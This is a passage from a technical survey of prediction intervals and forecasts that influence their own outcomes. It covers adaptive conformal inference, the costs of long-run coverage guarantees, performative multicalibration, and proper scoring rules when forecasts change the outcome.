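The coverage is an average over the random draw of the policy. Suppose the operator draws one policy 92% of the time, under which returns follow N(0, 1), and another 8% of the time, under which they follow N(10, 1). With unlimited data and the absolute return as the score, the 90% interval is ±2.29. It covers 97.8% of returns under the first policy and almost none under the second, so overall coverage is 90%.

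If the operator draws policy i with probability wᵢ, the policy's miss rate can in general be as high as α/wᵢ. A 90% interval therefore covers at least 80% of the episodes of a policy drawn half the time, but guarantees nothing for a policy drawn 10% of the time or less.

An operator that knows which policy it drew can calibrate each policy separately. The intervals become narrower, at 0 ± 1.645 and 10 ± 1.645, and each covers 90% of its own policy's returns. A finite interval at the 90% level needs at least nine calibration episodes, and collecting nine from the rarer policy takes about 113 episodes of the mixture on average. Separate calibration is impractical for the mixtures that no-regret algorithms produce, which can contain tens of thousands of policies.

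### Coverage over time

The alternating bank does not choose at random, and its data need not be exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give up the guarantee for each round and control the share of misses over many rounds. Their method replaces the fixed error rate α with a working level αₜ. In round t it returns the prediction set for level αₜ, checks whether the set missed the outcome, and updates the level:

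αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next set. A covered outcome raises the level by 0.001.

The proof that the share of misses approaches α has three steps:

1. If αₜ is below 0, the method returns the set of all outcomes, which cannot miss, so the level rises. If αₜ is above 1, it returns the empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. One update moves the level by less than η, so it always stays between −η and 1 + η.
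2. Adding up the updates gives α_{T+1} = α₁ + η Σ(α − errₜ). The average error over T rounds therefore differs from α by exactly (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(ηT).
3. By step 1, the size of this difference is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT).

Starting from α₁ = 0.1 with η = 0.01, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.91/100 = 0.0091, so the share of misses is between 9.09% and 10.91%. After 100 rounds the bound is 0.91, which is too loose to be useful.

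The proof requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if the environment responds to the current policy, earlier policies or the published set. It needs only the outcome of each round, which a lender doesn't observe for rejected applicants and often receives late for the others. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem.

In their tests the data shifted, but nobody reacted to the intervals. One test predicted the volatility of stock prices, and another predicted the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone. A fixed level lost coverage when the counts moved from one time zone to the next. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90% over any 300 consecutive counties, although with their step size of 0.005 the theorem allows average coverage over the whole night to miss 90% by about 6 percentage points.

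### The bank that alternates

When the one-number bank's forecasts alternate between 0 and 1.5, its delayed intervals, with a radius of 1.645, cover only 56% of losses. Covering 90% requires a radius of about 2.78.

This radius corresponds to a working level of about 0.0054. With η = 0.01, a single miss at that level pushes it below 0, and the next interval is infinite. The levels form a Markov chain, and in its long-run distribution about 19% of the bank's intervals are infinite. The finite ones cover the loss about 88% of the time. A step size of 0.001 would make infinite intervals rare, but the bound after 10,000 rounds would loosen to 0.09.

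*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses a second version of the method, which adjusts the radius directly. The radius rises by 0.9η after a miss and falls by 0.1η otherwise. With η = 0.1, and ignoring random variation, it goes from 1.645 to about 2.0 after 13 rounds and 2.6 after 80. By the same calculation as in step 2, reaching 2.78 takes (2.78 − 1.645)/0.1, or about 11, misses beyond the allowed 10%, however many rounds the bank runs. The long-run guarantee for this version requires bounded scores, but normally distributed losses produce unbounded ones.

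The bank could avoid most of this adjustment by choosing a better score. If it scores each loss by its distance from the forecast in use at the time, the scores have the same distribution in both phases of the cycle. Their 90% quantile is already 2.78, and the working level can stay near 0.1. Gibbs and Candès found the same effect with stock prices, where coverage varied much more when they did not divide the error by the predicted volatility. Adaptive updates would still be useful, because with finite samples this bank's forecast errors accumulate and the correct radius drifts.

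### What the average hides

If the bank needs only an upper limit on losses, a constant margin no longer gives the same coverage in both phases. Suppose the bank holds a reserve equal to the forecast plus 2.34. When the forecast is 0, losses average 1.5 and the reserve covers 80% of them. When the forecast is 1.5, losses average 0 and the reserve covers almost all of them. Coverage averages 90%, but anyone who knows the phase can tell whether the next reserve has 80% or nearly 100% coverage.

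When outcomes respond to the interval, long-run coverage can be exactly 90% even though every finite interval misses. Suppose people see each finite interval and act so that the outcome falls outside it. With η = 0.01, the level eventually settles into a repeating ten-round pattern of one finite interval, which misses the outcome, and nine infinite intervals, which always cover it. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that, in general, the long-run coverage frequency ensures neither reliable coverage at any one time nor informative sets.

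Gibbs and Candès do bound the miss rate in a single round, under much stronger assumptions. The environment has to follow a Markov chain that the intervals don't affect, and the score and its estimated quantiles have to stay fixed. The bound is small only if the correct level moves little from one round to the next, and in the reserve example that level jumps in every round.

### Results since 2021

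Much of the later work seeks guarantees over shorter periods. A follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds coverage over short periods, assuming that the probability of a miss changes smoothly with the level. It does not assume a Markov chain, a known amount of shift or a fixed model. An environment that reacts abruptly to a threshold can violate the smoothness assumption. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), other methods maintain coverage within chosen groups and ranges of thresholds. That paper itself studies settings where the learner sees only part of the feedback in each round.

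Gui and colleagues study the drawbacks of the long-run guarantee when the data turn out to be independent draws from one distribution, as they would be once a policy is frozen and its environment has finished reacting. They require the share of misses after T rounds to be within κT^(−β) of α, for every T and every sequence of data. A larger β makes the requirement stricter, and the original method with a constant step meets it with β = 1.

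Over a million rounds, the number of misses from perfect 90% intervals varies around 100,000 with a standard deviation of 300. The adaptive method with η = 0.01 always keeps the count within 91 of the target, so it has to depart from the correct intervals to meet this guarantee.

Gui and colleagues count the rounds in which a method and a perfect one differ on whether the outcome is covered. The smallest number that any method can guarantee grows like √T for β up to ½, and like T^β above that. Learning the distribution already causes on the order of √T differences, so the long-run guarantee raises the rate only when β exceeds ½. Their method achieves the best rate by running ordinary split conformal prediction and tracking the misses. It returns the set of all outcomes if another miss would break the limit, and the empty set if another success would. Adaptive updates with shrinking steps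 meet the same limit, but their differences from the perfect method grow faster, like T^((1+β)/2).

This suggests a β of ½ or less for an operator who expects its policy to settle but can't be sure. If the policy never settles, the long-run share of misses is still correct. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that settles only after many rounds, because it treats the data as either independent from the start or arbitrary. When the limit binds, the method returns a set that is useless for planning.

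Interval length is harder to control than coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares a method's average interval length with that of the shortest fixed interval that would have reached the target coverage. If the data arrive in random order, a method can match that length with nearly the target coverage. On arbitrary sequences, any method that stays within a fixed factor of that length must make several times the allowed number of misses in the worst case, and the multiple depends on the factor. No single method is optimal in both situations. When outcomes respond to the intervals, the comparison is less meaningful, because it judges the fixed interval on the outcomes that occurred and not on those it would have caused.

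### Forecasts that match outcomes on average

Another kind of claim concerns probabilities instead of sets. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani also published on Simon's question about election forecasts. Suppose a candidate would get 58% of the vote if the published forecast were 50%, but would lose 0.3 points for each point the forecast rises above 50%, because some supporters would stay at home. A forecast of 58% would then produce a result of 55.6%, but a forecast of about 56.2% would match the result.

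If the forecast p and the result g(p) both lie between 0 and 1, and g is continuous, then g(p) = p for some p, because g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 1. The 1954 papers used fixed-point theorems of this kind to prove that a correct forecast exists, but they gave no efficient method for finding one, and the argument fails if g jumps.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supplies a method that works even with jumps. A forecaster sees features x and announces p, and the outcome y, between 0 and 1, may depend on x and p in any way. The features themselves must not react, which excludes applicants who close credit lines to raise their scores. The forecasts should pass a list of tests c, each with values between −1 and 1:

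|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c on the list.

With the single test c = 1, forecasts and outcomes have to agree only on average, as in the 1954 papers. A test that equals 1 for applicants under 30 and 0 for everyone else requires them to agree on average within that group. Perdomo calls forecasts that pass every test in a list *performatively multicalibrated*.

One algorithm that Perdomo uses chooses each forecast in three steps:

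1. For every candidate forecast p, add up the past errors y − p, giving more weight to past cases and forecasts that resemble the new case and the candidate.
2. If the total is positive at p = 1, announce 1. If it is negative at p = 0, announce 0.
3. Otherwise the total changes sign between 0 and 1. Announce a p where it is zero.

Whatever the outcome, the new error either offsets the weighted total of past errors or comes when that total is zero. The total error on each test therefore grows only like √n over n rounds. After those rounds, the forecaster draws one of its past prediction rules at random for each new case, which is the same conversion that produces stable mixtures. With 100 tests that vary continuously with p, and 95% confidence, the guaranteed ε is about 0.02 after a million rounds.

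The strength of the guarantee depends on which tests are used. With the single test c = 1, this algorithm outputs only 0 or 1, and these forecasts can match the average outcome while being useless for any individual. The guarantee is also weaker for smaller groups. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, an ε of 0.02 allows the average forecast to be wrong by up to 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

Forecasts that pass every test can still be poor. In Perdomo's example, announcing a forecast p makes the probability that y = 1 equal to p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. No single forecast is right, but an even mixture of 0.5 and a number just above it passes every test that varies continuously with p. This mixture is performatively stable, yet its squared error is about 0.25, essentially the highest any forecast can have, because the outcome is close to a coin toss. Always announcing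 0 or always announcing 1 would be slightly miscalibrated but would have a squared error of only 0.01.

#### Why this does not give informative sets

For a yes-or-no outcome, calibrated probabilities can produce valid prediction sets. If borrowers with forecasts above 0.9 default at least 90% of the time, the set "default" is valid for them, and a similar rule works for forecasts below 0.1. For forecasts in between, the set has to contain both outcomes. Perdomo's mixture always forecasts about 0.5, so its sets always contain both.

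Mahrous and Di Pietro use this distinction to explain why Perdomo's theorem does not contradict their impossibility result for L of 1 or more. Calibration limits a model's predicted probabilities, while an informative set has to exclude an outcome. In the upward environment of their pair, a forecast of 0.5 causes a default rate of 0.5 + h for a tiny h, so it is almost perfectly calibrated, as is nearly every other forecast. But the bank cannot learn from this calibration that the stable default rate is close to 1.

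Returns pose a further problem because two sets of returns can have the same average but different spreads. Returns that are always 0.5 and returns that are 0 or 1 with equal probability both average 0.5, but a 90% interval for the second kind has to include both 0 and 1.

### Paying for a forecast that changes the outcome

An operator might hope to get honest uncertainty statements by rewarding accuracy. A *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome, and it is *proper* if an honest forecast has the highest expected reward. For example, the Brier score is minus the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The standard theory assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

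*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) begins by replacing the single forecast with one forecast for each action that people might take in response. In the earlier bank example, loan officers relax their standards after a negative forecast and tighten them otherwise, so no single forecast is right. The pair "1 above budget if officers relax, 1 below if they tighten" is right whatever the bank announces. If losses are normal with variance 1 in each case, the intervals 1 ± 1.645 (relaxed standards) and −1 ± 1.645 (tightened standards) each cover 90% of the losses.

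This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the recorded action, and nothing else influences both. Boeken and colleagues prove that the action must separate the forecast from the outcome in this way for the causal diagram alone to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

Proper scoring rules can still reward dishonest forecasts. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker chooses between two actions and takes the one with the higher forecast probability of success. The true probabilities are 0.5 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to the first action and gets an expected Brier score of −0.25. A forecaster who falsely reports 0.2 for the first action leads the decision-maker to the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and gets about −0.19. The decision-maker never takes the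 first action, so the false forecast is never checked against an outcome.

Their impossibility theorem generalises the example. For any ordinary scoring rule that scores correct forecasts of some outcomes higher than correct forecasts of others, some mapping from forecasts to actions makes an incorrect forecast score higher than a correct one. This holds even when the outcome depends only on the action. A similar incentive would arise for return intervals if an operator rewarded narrow ones, since a forecaster could steer the operator towards policies with predictable returns.

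Boeken and colleagues offer two ways out:

- If the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest forecast utility, it can pay the forecaster the utility it actually obtains, plus a small proper score for the forecast of the chosen action. The extra score must be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions, so the decision-maker has to know a lower limit on that gap.
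- It can pay for the distance between the forecast and the outcomes that the forecast caused, without penalizing outcomes that are hard to predict. For the Brier score with n observations of one action, a success rate of p̂ and a forecast f, an unbiased estimate of this distance is (p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

With the second method, the dishonest forecaster in the example gains nothing by lying, because both forecasts have an expected distance of zero. The forecaster also loses nothing, because the decision-maker still never tries the first action. If the decision-maker takes every action with some positive probability, only a forecast that is correct for all of them has the best expected payment.
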